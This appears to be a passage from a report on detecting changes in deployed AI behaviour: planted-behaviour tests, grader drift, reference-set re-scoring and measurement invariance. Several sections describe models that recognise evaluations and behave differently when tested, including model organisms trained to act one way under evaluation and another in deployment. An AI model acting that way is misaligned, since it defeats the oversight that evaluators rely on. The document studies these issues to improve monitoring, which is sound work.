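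The amount of training can be an even worse guide. Northen and Wang (2026), in *Beyond the greenwash*, planted a preference for protecting people and living systems in three copies of a model, using light, medium and heavy training. They then gave the original model and the copies decisions in which business pressure favoured irreversible harm. At the highest pressure, the original chose harm in 17 of 22 scenarios, the lightly trained copy in 1, the medium in 4 and the heavily trained in 7. The evaluation detected the planted preference in every copy, but the preference appeared weaker in the copies with more training.

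Northen and Wang interpret this as a real difference in behaviour, with heavier training producing a less robust preference. If so, the evaluation measured the behaviour correctly, and the amount of training was the wrong measure of dose. But they trained each copy only once, and the differences between copies were small. The three copies' combined scores across all pressure levels ranged from 0.004 to 0.086, while updating a software library moved the original model's score from 0.250 to 0.196. In a monthly record, a drop of that size would look like an improvement in behaviour.

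### Simulated signals in gravitational-wave detectors

Physicists have a similar problem when a gravitational-wave detector records nothing. Either no wave strong enough to detect arrived, or the detector or the analysis missed one. They test for the second possibility by adding simulated signals, called *injections*.

*Validating gravitational-wave detections* (Biwer, Barker and colleagues, 2016) describes two kinds of injection used at LIGO, a pair of detectors in the United States. A software injection adds a simulated signal to data already recorded, much as a planted defect gives the grader a faulty answer. A hardware injection moves the detector's mirrors to imitate a passing wave, which tests everything from the mirrors to the final analysis. Planting a behaviour in a model is closer to a hardware injection. Physicists use both, because software injections are better suited to tests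 that need very large numbers of signals.

LIGO has also used blind injections, which only a small team knew about. According to *The LIGO Open Science Center* (2014), the data analysts learned of them only after finishing their searches. An AI evaluation team could have a colleague secretly replace the ordinary system with an altered one in some months. This would also test how people respond, including whether anyone dismisses a real rise as noise.

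*Compact Binary Coalescence Sensitivity Estimates with Injection Campaigns* (Essick, Coughlin and colleagues, 2025) reports 3,974,400 injections for the first part of the detectors' fourth observing run, far more than in any test of an AI evaluation described here. The searches recovered 476,415 of them, or about 12%. The share is low because physicists deliberately include many faint signals to find out where detection stops.

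They can then reweight the results to estimate the detection rate for a different mix of signals. The same calculation works for planted behaviours. Suppose half the planted cases are blatant and half are mild, and the evaluation detects 80% of the blatant ones and 20% of the mild ones, or 50% overall. If the operator expects 90% of real cases to be mild, the estimated detection rate for real cases is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%.

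Reweighting fails if real signals include a kind that nobody injected. Essick and colleagues warn that the calculation would still produce a number, but with a "silent truncation error". Earlier injection campaigns had left out some combinations of high spin and low mass. The equivalent in an AI evaluation would be a list of planted tendencies that omits the one the model later develops.

Repeating the injections also lets physicists tell a change in the detector from a change in the rate of cosmic collisions. *GWTC-5.0* (2026), a catalogue of detections, reports that sensitivity was about 20% better in the second part of the run than in the first, so physicists would expect more detections even if the collision rate had stayed the same. An operator who repeats the planted-behaviour test every month can likewise correct for a change in the grader or the conducting model.

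### How planted tendencies differ from natural change

Nobody can predict what the next unintended change in an AI system will look like, and planted tendencies may be easier to detect than natural ones. In the Bloom test, the system prompt described each quirk in the same words that the evaluation used to generate its scenarios. A natural change would not match the evaluation's definition so closely.

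Tendencies trained into a model have a similar weakness as test cases. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of its internal workings, and that a tendency spread more widely through the model may be harder to find.

Training can also damage a model in other ways. Wang and colleagues re-examined published model organisms that follow a hidden rule when deciding, for example, whether to buy a car. The models' chat quality averaged 85.7% of the original model's, and their reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original's. An evaluation might distinguish such a model from the original by its clumsy answers rather than by the planted tendency. Damage can also make a behaviour harder to find. When asked to explain its decision, one of these models gave no reason. A useful control is a copy of the original trained in the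 same way on harmless material, which should have similar damage but not the tendency.

Planted tendencies don't have to be obvious, however. Northen and Wang used a system prompt to make the original model speak warmly about sustainability but base its decisions on short-term business results. Its combined score for harmful choices rose from 0.250 to 0.973. The evaluation scored decisions, not wording, so the warm language did not hide the change. A grader that rated only the tone of the answers might have recorded an improvement.

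### Models that recognise a test

A model may recognise a test and behave there as it did before, even though its behaviour in ordinary use has changed. Scores would then stay flat even with a sensitive grader and plenty of data. Planting an ordinary quirk does not reveal this problem, because a model instructed to flatter everyone, for example, does so both inside and outside the test.

Evaluators often measure a model's recognition that it is being tested, known as *evaluation awareness*, by counting how often its reasoning mentions that it might be in a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite evidence that this count can be badly misleading. The UK AI Security Institute compared two versions of Claude. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But spontaneous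 mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so an operator who tracked only those would have concluded that awareness was declining.

Donnelly and colleagues tried to detect silent recognition in a model organism. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believed it was being evaluated, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They tested whether three kinds of tool for reading a model's internal activations could predict the sign. The best versions of each kind had median scores between 0.63 and 0.72 across four benchmarks, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect prediction. None was reliable, even though this model relied on conspicuous cues such as the format of exam questions.

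Recognising a test matters for a flat score only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence that it does is mixed. Donnelly and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which models that mentioned being tested often behaved more safely. They also cite a study that added or removed such remarks and found at most small effects on open models' answers.

### Pairing test-like and deployment-like prompts

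A more direct approach is to give the system the same task twice, once with signs of a test and once with signs of ordinary use. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) did this with open models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. In 2,587 pairs of prompts, one 8-billion-parameter model flatly refused 16.5% of requests presented as real and 10.7% of those presented as hypothetical. The share of requests it carried out barely changed, because ambiguous answers replaced most of the missing refusals.

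In a second experiment, 35 models received harmful requests with different introductions. They complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. When Nayan and colleagues ran identical harmless prompts through the same procedure, the difference was close to zero, so the procedure did not create the effect. But because both introductions made the models more cautious, the models may have been responding to a more serious tone rather than to the presence of a test.

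The results also depended on the grader. A language-model grader found 21 significant effects among 140 combinations of model and introduction, while a simple keyword search found only one. An operator who used only the keyword search would have concluded that the models behaved almost identically under every introduction.

For monitoring, the change over time in the gap between test-like and deployment-like scores is more useful than the gap itself. Suppose both versions of the prompts get a flattery score of 2.5 in January. By June, the test-like version still gets 2.5, but the deployment-like version gets 3.5. If the prompts and grader are the same in both months, a fixed difference in wording can't explain the new gap. Someone tracking only the test-like score would have missed the change.

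A gap that stays at zero is weaker evidence, because the model may take both versions for a test. The model trained by Donnelly and colleagues produced its sign in 99.7% of answers on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions. A system prompt describing the setting as deployment lowered this only to 98.3%, while one saying it was not an evaluation lowered it to 0.1%. Describing the setting as deployment does not rule out a test, and the questions still looked like an exam. The deployment-like version therefore needs the content and layout of real use as well as a label.

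The tester can check the pairs with another planted behaviour by using a system prompt that tells the model to flatter users unless the conversation looks like a test. If the paired prompts show no gap for this model, finding no gap for the ordinary system is weak evidence that its behaviour is stable. Donnelly and colleagues describe an earlier model organism of this kind, which other researchers had trained to add type hints (a kind of annotation) to its Python code during evaluations but not in deployment.

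## Re-scoring a fixed set of answers to detect changes in the grader

Tests with planted defects or behaviours show how an evaluation responded at the time. If the grader changes afterwards, those results may no longer hold, and the new grader may hide a change in the AI's behaviour that the old one would have shown.

In the earlier cancellation example, flattery rose from 3 to 5, but grader B's average stayed at 2.5 because the grader had begun to score every answer 1.0 lower. Suppose a new version of the grader's underlying model caused this change.

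*Grader drift* is a change in how a grader scores the same material. To detect it, an operator can have the current grader periodically re-score a *fixed reference set* of answers, which many papers call an anchor set. For example, the reference answers might average 2.5 under the old version of grader B and 1.5 under the new one. The system cannot have caused this fall, because the answers are the same. If the system's monthly average did not change when the grader did, subtracting the change in the reference average gives 0 − (−1.0) = 1.0 points, the rise that the old version would have shown.

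### Cancellation among human voters

Human judgments can hide a change in the same way. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one, a tie, or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. The models improved so much that an average model from the last month had an expected score of about 78% against one from the first. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4% of votes in the first month and 20.6% in the last.

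In 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that had not changed, the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose when the same voters judged the same pair more than a month apart. The voters had apparently become harder to satisfy, which offset the improvement in the models.

Of 18 unchanged models with enough votes, 17 seemed to be getting worse, and the average trend across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. For each model, Chen, Zheng and Zhu then estimated the drift from pairs that did not include that model. Subtracting this estimate reduced the trend to 0.19 points a month.

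However, the models stayed the same while the prompts were new. The rise persisted on easy English prompts and after adjustments for difficulty, but the data contained no text, so harder questions may still explain part of it. Re-scoring fixed answers to fixed prompts would rule this out.

### Three ways a new version can differ

Subtracting the drift works only if it affects all answers equally. Zhang and Yang examined whether this holds when a newer version of a model replaces an older one as the grader. They used 348 research proposals adapted from submissions to machine-learning conferences, along with reviewers' ratings. Older and newer versions of three open models, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral-Small, scored the proposals with the same prompt. Because the researchers ran fixed copies of the models, no hidden update could affect the results.

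They distinguish three kinds of change, which correspond to the three parts of the formula score = g(w·z + b).

| Change | Part of the formula | Sign in the reference scores | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved offset | b | Scores shift but the order stays the same | Adjust scores by the measured shift |
| Changed order | w | Some answers swap places | Re-score old answers with the new version, or keep the old version |
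| Lost resolution | g | Most answers get the same score | Do not use the new version |

If a new version of the grader ranks answers in a different order, adjusting the old scores can't correct for the change. Suppose the old version adds up accuracy and clarity with equal weight. An answer with accuracy 3 and clarity 1 gets a total of 4, and so does an answer with accuracy 1 and clarity 3. If the new version gives accuracy a weight of 1.5 and clarity a weight of 0.5, the totals become 5 and 3. No formula can turn the old total of 4 into both. The operator therefore has to keep the answers as well as their scores.

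The next table shows the results for the three version changes, with shifts in standard deviations. Rank agreement is Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Version change | Shift on 48 reference proposals | Shift on other proposals | Agreement between versions | Each version's agreement with itself (old, new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 0.70, 0.68 |
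| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 0.51 | 0.70, 0.82 |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 0.34, 0.76 |

Qwen's change was mainly a uniform shift in its scores. Gemma's average score on the other proposals changed only slightly, and the change was not statistically significant, but its ranking of the proposals changed. The newer version scored the weakest third of proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower than the older version did, and the strongest third 0.43 higher. With a reference set of only weak proposals, the grader would have seemed much stricter, and with only strong proposals, more lenient.

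Even for Qwen, an adjustment could correct the average but not the individual scores. A straight line fitted to the whole pool removed less than 8% of the variation in how far each proposal's score had moved. The same was true for Gemma.

One possible explanation is that newer versions know more about the subject. When Zhang and Yang gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same facts about each proposal, the gap between versions narrowed by only 0.06 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. But the facts covered only about 5% of the weaknesses reviewers identified, so better-chosen facts might have narrowed the gap more.

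### A grader that gave nearly everything the same score

Mistral-Small 3.2 gave the same score to 93% of the 300 proposals outside the reference set, and 86% of pairs tied. The average alone made the change from version 3.1 look like ordinary leniency.

Other checks would not have revealed the problem. The software read a valid score from all 252 outputs the researchers inspected, and the written explanations were specific to each proposal and shared few phrases. When a separate prompt asked only for a list of defects, version 3.2 listed an average of 8.75 for flawed proposals and 8.0 for good ones, whereas version 3.1 had listed slightly more for the good ones. This suggests that 3.2 could still tell the proposals apart and that the failure lay in turning its assessment into a number, though 12 proposals of each kind are too few to establish that it was better than 3.1 at finding defects.

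The new version would even have looked better on a repeatability check. When the researchers ran version 3.1 twice and selected the top 30% of proposals each time, 38% of the selection changed. With version 3.2, only 2.7% changed, because nearly all the proposals tied and the software broke the ties the same way each time.

Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored part of the resolution. The table shows results for the 48 reference proposals at the usual sampling temperature.

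| Version and prompt | Share with the most common score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1, original prompt | 42% | 0.94 |
| 3.1, reworded prompt | 60% | 0.87 |
| 3.2, original prompt | 90% | 0.31 |
| 3.2, reworded prompt | 65% | 0.53 |

Changing the sampling temperature made little difference with the original prompt. The problem did not appear when version 3.2 reviewed code. There, the most common score accounted for only 31% of results, and the scores separated correct code from buggy code about as well as those of version 3.1. An operator therefore can't assume that a version that worked on one grading task is safe for another.

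### A check before switching versions

Zhang and Yang propose a check that takes about 200 calls to the graders. The operator has both versions score a reference set that includes answers known to be good and answers known to be flawed, then asks three questions in order:

1. Does the new version give more than half the answers the same score, or separate good from flawed answers by less than 0.30 standard deviations? If so, do not use it.
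2. Do the two versions' rankings agree less well than either version agrees with itself? If so, re-score the old answers or keep the old version.
3. Do more than 10% of the answers move across the pass mark? If so, adjust the scores.

The thresholds for separation and for the pass mark were tried on two pairs of commercial models. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the reference proposals and still clearly separated good ones from flawed ones. With 12.5% of the proposals crossing the pass mark, the check recommended an adjustment. On 220 other proposals, the shift was 0.73 standard deviations and 33% crossed the pass mark, which an adjustment based on the reference set reduced to 19%. The recommendation was right, but the shift measured on the reference set was more than a third too small. The check also recommended an adjustment for the change from DeepSeek's V4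 Flash to V4 Pro, but this was not tested on a larger pool.

The thresholds are provisional, because Zhang and Yang chose them after seeing much of their data. The second question also seems too strict. Agreement between versions was lower than either version's agreement with itself for all three open models and for the GPT pair (0.85, compared with 0.89 and 0.92). Taken literally, the rule would require re-scoring in all four cases, although they treat Qwen and GPT as suitable for adjustment. An operator would need to decide how large a drop in agreement matters.

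The choice of reference answers also affects the check. About 24 answers, including both good and flawed ones, were enough for graders that worked normally. When the researchers drew eight answers at random, 62% of the draws did not allow a comparison between the two kinds. Mistral-Small 3.2's separation between good and flawed answers was close to the threshold, and resampling the reference set triggered the low-separation warning only 51% of the time. The share of identical scores was a much clearer warning sign.

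### How many answers to re-score

How many reference answers an operator needs depends on the size of the shift they want to detect. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli measured five version changes on 977 Portuguese essays, which the graders scored from 0 to 1,000.

| Version change | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
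| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain. Sunkavalli then drew small samples of essays to see how often comparing each essay's old and new scores would detect the shift. With 20 essays, this method detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, required about 100 essays.

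These results fit the usual formula for the minimum detectable effect. The differences between an essay's old and new scores had standard deviations of 47 to 104 points, depending on the version change. With 20 essays, the minimum detectable effect is therefore between about 29 points (2.8 × 47 / √20) and 65 points (2.8 × 104 / √20). Each score was an average of three runs, so an operator who runs the grader only once per essay would probably need more essays.

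An unnoticed change in the grader's version can create a false trend as well as hide a real one. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two rounds of grading, essays of the same quality would score 133 points lower. In a simulation with no real change in essay quality, Sunkavalli calibrated each version on 100 human-scored essays. This reduced the false decline to 0.1 points on average, and the error in a single deployment was within about 13 points 95% of the time.

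A test that asks a grader to choose the better of two answers can miss a shift that would distort a chart of average scores. If a new version of the grader scores every answer 1.0 lower, its choice between two answers stays the same. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) used this kind of test and found no reliable change in accuracy in any of nine comparisons between neighbouring releases of the MiniMax model. Its result therefore may not conflict with the evidence that new versions change scores.

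Operators also need to collect the old version's reference scores while that version is still available. One provider withdrew Sonnet 4 from Sunkavalli's account partway through the study. Every grader was due to re-score a set of 12 essays at three points, and the withdrawal was discovered when all 12 requests to Sonnet 4 were refused. After such a withdrawal, an operator can still compare the new version with stored reference scores, but can't run the old version on anything new.

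### Changes that nobody announces

Models can also change while keeping the same name. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a one-letter prompt to 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months. They tested whether the probabilities each model assigned to possible first words or word fragments of its reply had shifted, and found 37 likely changes in 29 of the models.

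This method is very sensitive and costs about $0.14 a year per model at GPT-4.1's prices, but only some providers reveal the probabilities. A detected change may also come from new hardware or software and not affect scores. When the method detects a change, an operator could re-score the reference set immediately instead of waiting for the next scheduled check.

Re-scoring the reference set more often raises the risk of a false alarm, because each ordinary significance test can produce one. With 12 independent monthly tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46% if nothing changes. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated an operator who runs a z-test, a standard test for a shift in an average, after every new reference score. This procedure raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another.

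### Telling a changed grader from a changed system

Li proposes two tests that let an operator check the results at any time without increasing the false-alarm rate. All scores are on a scale from 0 to 1.

- **The system test** looks for a decline in new answers. A cheap grader scores all of them, and a stronger grader scores a sample, usually 30%. The test combines both sets of scores to check whether quality has fallen by more than 0.05 on any criterion for any topic.
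- **The grader test** uses 200 fixed answers with human scores. After every fifth new answer, the stronger grader re-scores one of the fixed answers, chosen at random. The test checks whether the gap between the grader's scores and the human scores has changed since monitoring began.

Both tests work like a series of bets. In the grader test, g = (y − h + 1)/2 converts the gap between the grader's score y and the human score h to a number from 0 to 1, and q is the average of g when monitoring began. A running total starts at 1. After each re-scored answer, the test multiplies the total by

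1 + λ(q − g),

where λ is a stake chosen only from earlier results. If the grader has not changed, g averages q, so the multiplier averages 1 and the total has no tendency to grow. If the grader has become stricter, g tends to be lower than q and the total grows. A second total, with the sign reversed, detects greater leniency.

When the multiplier averages 1, the chance that the total will ever reach 100 is at most 1 in 100, however often the operator checks. Five criteria and two directions give ten totals, so raising the alarm when any of them reaches 100 limits the overall false-alarm rate to 10%. Suppose q is 0.5, λ is 1 and the grader's scores fall by 0.2, which lowers g to 0.4. Ignoring noise, each re-scored answer multiplies the total by 1.1, so the total passes 100 after 49 re-scored answers. By then the system has written about 245 new answers.

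A stricter grader also lowers the scores of new answers, so the system test may raise an alarm before the grader test does. To avoid blaming the system too soon, Li adds a *guard window*, a waiting period measured in new answers. The procedure then returns one of three verdicts:

- **"None"** if neither test raises an alarm.
- **"Judge"** if the grader test raises an alarm before the system test, or no later than the end of the guard window that follows the system test's alarm.
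- **"System"** if the system test raises an alarm and the guard window ends without one from the grader test.

Li simulated streams of 1,200 answers with a change after the 300th, using assistant replies from the HelpSteer2 dataset and summaries from TL;DR. In one experiment, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the stronger grader, which raised average scores by at most 0.07 on any criterion. In another, the grader received a stricter prompt, and in some runs the system declined at the same time.

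| Result | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| New version detected, 200 fixed answers, one re-scored per 5 new answers | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| New version detected, 50 fixed answers, one re-scored per 20 new answers | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt blamed on the system, guard window of 50 answers | 29 of 120 | 5 of 120 |
| Stricter prompt blamed on the system, guard window of 300 answers | 10 of 120 | 0 of 120 |
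| "Judge" verdicts when nothing had changed | 2 of 60 | 2 of 60 |

The procedure never returned a verdict of "system" for the new version of the grader, partly because that version was more lenient and the system test reacts only to falling scores. The stricter prompt was a harder test because it lowered scores. Using too few reference answers can make the verdict misleading as well as less sensitive. In a further simulation, the grader caused scores to fall by 0.25, and the procedure with the smaller reference set wrongly returned "system" in 48 of 60 HelpSteer2 runs.

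The system may have declined even when the verdict is "none". With the larger reference set, the procedure missed 17 of 60 real declines in the system on HelpSteer2. If the grader became more lenient and exactly offset a decline, the system test would not detect the decline. The verdict would be "judge", which by design does not rule out a change in the system. The operator would then need to adjust for the change in the grader, or have one version of the grader score both the old and new answers.

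Some declines appear only when the operator monitors subgroups separately. Li simulated a drop in helpfulness, at two severities, that affected only creative-writing requests. A test that pooled all topics missed the milder drop in every run, even when the stronger grader scored 30% of the answers. Separate tests for each topic detected it in about half the runs when that grader scored 20% of the answers, and in nearly three quarters when it scored 30%. But the grader test pools its reference answers across topics, so it could miss a change that affects only how the grader scores code, for example.

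### An unchanged grader may still be insensitive

If the reference scores stay constant, the grader has probably not changed by more than the minimum detectable effect. This doesn't show that the grader can detect a change in behaviour, because a grader that gives every answer a 4 would also produce constant scores.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) argues that a grader's biases and blind spots cancel in a before-and-after comparison if they stay the same. A constant offset, such as Grader A's 4, does cancel, but a weak response, such as its slope of 0.1, still makes a rise in flattery look small. The paper acknowledges that a change entirely within the grader's blind spots would go undetected.

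A better reference set includes answers at several known levels of the behaviour, such as the versions with planted flattery described earlier. Suppose a new version of grader B scores 1.9 + 0.2z instead of 1 + 0.5z.

| Planted flattery | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The overall average is the same, so an operator who checked only that would find no drift. The scores at each level show that the slope has fallen from 0.5 to 0.2, so a rise in flattery from 3 to 5 would now increase the monthly average by 0.4 points instead of 1.0.

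The reference answers also need to resemble what the system currently writes. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged grader can come to agree less with human judgments when users make new kinds of request. Old reference answers would not reveal this. Newer graders may also recognise old answers. In the experiment with research proposals, the newer Qwen recognised 29% of the proposals it was asked about, and the older one 12%. The newer model's scores had shifted more on the proposals it recognised, but these were also older and better, so recognition may not be the cause.

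Netflix combines a reference set with new examples. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes graders that check short explanations of why the service recommends a title. The team started with about 900 explanations that people had rated. Just over half were failures, although failures were much rarer in practice. During tests, people rated about 300 new explanations each week, which the team used to check whether the graders still agreed with people and then added to the set.

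Adding new answers changes the set's average even if the grader stays the same, so the operator should track the original answers separately. New human ratings can drift too, as the votes on Chatbot Arena did. If the grader and the human raters begin to disagree, the operator can have people re-rate some of the original answers to check whether human raters' standards have changed.

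## Psychometric tests of whether scores mean the same over time

Re-scoring old answers shows whether the grader has changed, but not whether the rubric still measures the behaviour in new answers. Suppose a developer trains a system to stop opening its replies with compliments, but the system still overrates people's work. Scores on a criterion about opening compliments will then be lower for the same level of flattery, even though the grader hasn't changed.

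Psychometricians, who study measurement in psychology and education, have a similar problem when they compare pupils or patients at two dates. They need *measurement invariance*, which means that equal underlying levels give equal expected scores at both times or in both groups. *Position* (2025), which argues against evaluating AI with human tests, calls invariance a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations. Tests for invariance use scores on several *items*, such as test questions or rubric criteria, because a single total does not show how its parts changed.

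### A separate line for each criterion

The usual starting point is the *factor model*:

item score = intercept + loading × underlying level + error

The underlying level, or *factor*, is what all the items are meant to measure, such as flattery. The *loading* is how much an item's score rises when the level rises by one unit, and the *intercept* is the expected score when the level is zero. The error covers everything else that affects the score. Grader B's line, 1 + 0.5z, has this form, with an intercept of 1 and a loading of 0.5. But a factor model gives each criterion its own line and estimates the level from the scores.

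Researchers fit the model to the scores from both dates, then require more and more of its parts to be equal.

| Level of invariance | What must be the same at both dates | What the operator can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items measure which factor | Only the general structure |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Differences between answers within each date |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average levels |
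| Strict | Also the error variances | The spread of scores and the share above a threshold |

*The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, a study of European survey data, explains that passing the second step means a one-unit increase has the same meaning in every group. Even then, the groups may not be on the same scale, because their intercepts can differ.

That is why comparing averages requires scalar invariance. If all items have the same loading, then

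change in average score = average change in intercepts + loading × change in level.

Metric invariance fixes the loading but allows any change in the intercepts, which can cancel out the change in level.

Most studies skip the strict level because it doesn't affect comparisons of averages, according to *Harmonisation of assessments of attention, social, emotional, and behaviour problems*, which compares two questionnaires about children. The strict level matters more to an operator who tracks the share of answers above a threshold. Suppose flattery scores follow a normal distribution with an average of 3, and the threshold is 4. If extra measurement error doubles the standard deviation from 0.5 to 1, the share above the threshold rises from 2% to 16%, although the average level of flattery is the same.

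Some comparisons fail at the first level. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) gave 244 language models a questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits. The models' answers did not separate into five traits as human answers do. Four of the five were almost indistinguishable, with correlations of at least 0.92. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) gives an example closer to AI monitoring, in which a prompt that measures uncertainty in one model may measure refusal policy in another.

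### A flat average with opposite explanations

Suppose a flattery rubric has four criteria, each scored from 1 to 6 with a loading of 0.5:

1. The answer overstates the quality of the user's work.
2. It leaves out the work's main flaw.
3. It opens with a compliment.
4. It uses superlatives.

Between January and June, flattery rises from 3 to 5, which should raise every score by 1. But the developer has also trained the system to avoid compliments and superlatives, so scores on criteria 3 and 4 are now 2 points lower at any given level of flattery.

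| Criterion | January | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Overstates quality | 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 | 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 | +1 |
| 2. Leaves out main flaw | 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 | 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 | +1 |
| 3. Opens with a compliment | 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5 | 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 | −1 |
| 4. Uses superlatives | 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5 | 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 | −1 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |

To estimate the change in flattery, the operator needs *linking items* (psychometricians call them anchor items), which are assumed to work identically at both dates. If criteria 1 and 2 are the linking items, their rise of 1 point means flattery rose by 1 / 0.5 = 2 units. If criteria 3 and 4 are the linking items, flattery fell by 2 units, and the intercepts of criteria 1 and 2 must have risen by 2 points.

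Both explanations predict exactly the same scores, so more data of the same kind would not distinguish them. A third explanation is that no criterion changed its meaning, but the rubric measures two tendencies that moved in opposite directions. Correlations can help test this explanation, because if there are two separate tendencies, criteria 1 and 2 should correlate more strongly across answers than criteria 1 and 3 do.

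The scores on the four criteria did change by different amounts. With equal loadings and unchanged intercepts, they should all have changed by the same amount, so a test for scalar invariance would fail here. An operator who looks at each criterion would therefore know that the flat average needs an explanation.

A uniform shift gives no such warning. If all four intercepts fall by 1 while flattery rises by 2, every score stays the same and the test for scalar invariance passes. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, show why this is true in general. For an item with loading a and intercept d, adding any amount c to the level θ and subtracting a × c from the intercept gives

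a(θ + c) + (d − ac) = aθ + d.

The prediction is the same for every value of c, so the scores cannot reveal a shift that affects all items in proportion to their loadings. A grader that becomes stricter on everything produces roughly this pattern, and the version changes in *LLM Judges as Raters* show that large shifts in severity occur. Item-level tests therefore complement a fixed reference set but can't replace it.

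### Evidence for choosing the linking items

An item shows *differential item functioning* (DIF) if its expected score differs between two groups or dates at the same underlying level. Psychometricians call a real change in the level itself *impact*. In the example, criteria 3 and 4 show DIF between January and June, while the rise in flattery from 3 to 5 is impact.

Re-scoring January's answers in June would help show which explanation is right. If a change in the grader had raised the intercepts of criteria 1 and 2, the old answers would now score 2 points higher on both. If the old answers' scores stay the same, the answers themselves must have changed between January and June. But the system might, for example, have started to leave out flaws because its answers got shorter, not because it became more flattering. To tell which, someone would have to read the answers, or have people rate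 their overall flattery without using the four criteria.

Researchers often try to solve the problem statistically by assuming *partial invariance*, where they allow some items to change ("free" them) and use the rest as linking items. *Revising the self-report strengths and difficulties questionnaire for cross-country comparisons* freed one item at a time, starting with the one that most improved the model's fit. In the flattery example, freeing either pair would give an equally good fit.

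Other methods make an assumption about the overall pattern of changes. For the same four scores, these assumptions give very different answers.

| Assumption | Estimated change in flattery |
|---|---|
| Criteria 1 and 2 are unchanged | +2 |
| Criteria 3 and 4 are unchanged | −2 |
| Changes in the intercepts average zero | 0 |
| The total size of the changes is as small as possible | Anything from −2 to +2 |

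The last rule favours the explanation supported by most items. If a fifth criterion with the same loading had risen by 1, the rule would give a single answer, +2. In an example from Wallin and Huang, three of five items are unchanged and the other two have shifted by 0.6 and 0.8, so the median shift is zero and the rule gives the correct answer. If a researcher used the item that shifted by 0.8 as the only linking item, the three unchanged items would all appear to have shifted by −0.8, and the group's average level would appear to be 0.8 higher than it is. But the rule fails if a single cause, such as a new grader, has shifted most of the items.

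The choice of linking item can greatly change the conclusions drawn from real data. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) compared two groups of students who took the same exam. When the first item was the link, nearly all the others seemed to differ in difficulty between the groups. When another item was used instead, only three differed substantially, including the first.

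### The 1986 reading anomaly

This problem arose in 1986 with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of pupils to track achievement across the United States. Its reading scores suggested a substantial fall since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds, but a slight improvement among 13-year-olds.

In *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control as causes of the drop in reading scores. They could not rule out changes in the assessment process, and concluded that existing data were not enough to estimate the effect of those changes. Rothman (1988) reported in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* that a panel of experts blamed changes in the test's design and administration, but that one member, the Harvard education professor Jeanne Chall, argued that the declines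 were real.

Officials collected new evidence during the 1988 assessment to investigate the large falls in 1986 reading scores. *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) reports that reading had declined only slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986, then returned to its 1984 level. The large falls probably occurred because pupils met the 1984 questions in a different context in 1986. A question can therefore become harder or easier without any change in its wording. The analysts still described the results as "not fully understood", and officials again left the 1986 scores out of the trend.

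The analysts advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." NAEP now has two programmes, as Kolen describes in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*. The main programme can change with the curriculum, while the long-term one has kept nearly the same questions and procedures. An AI developer could likewise keep an old test unchanged while improving another.

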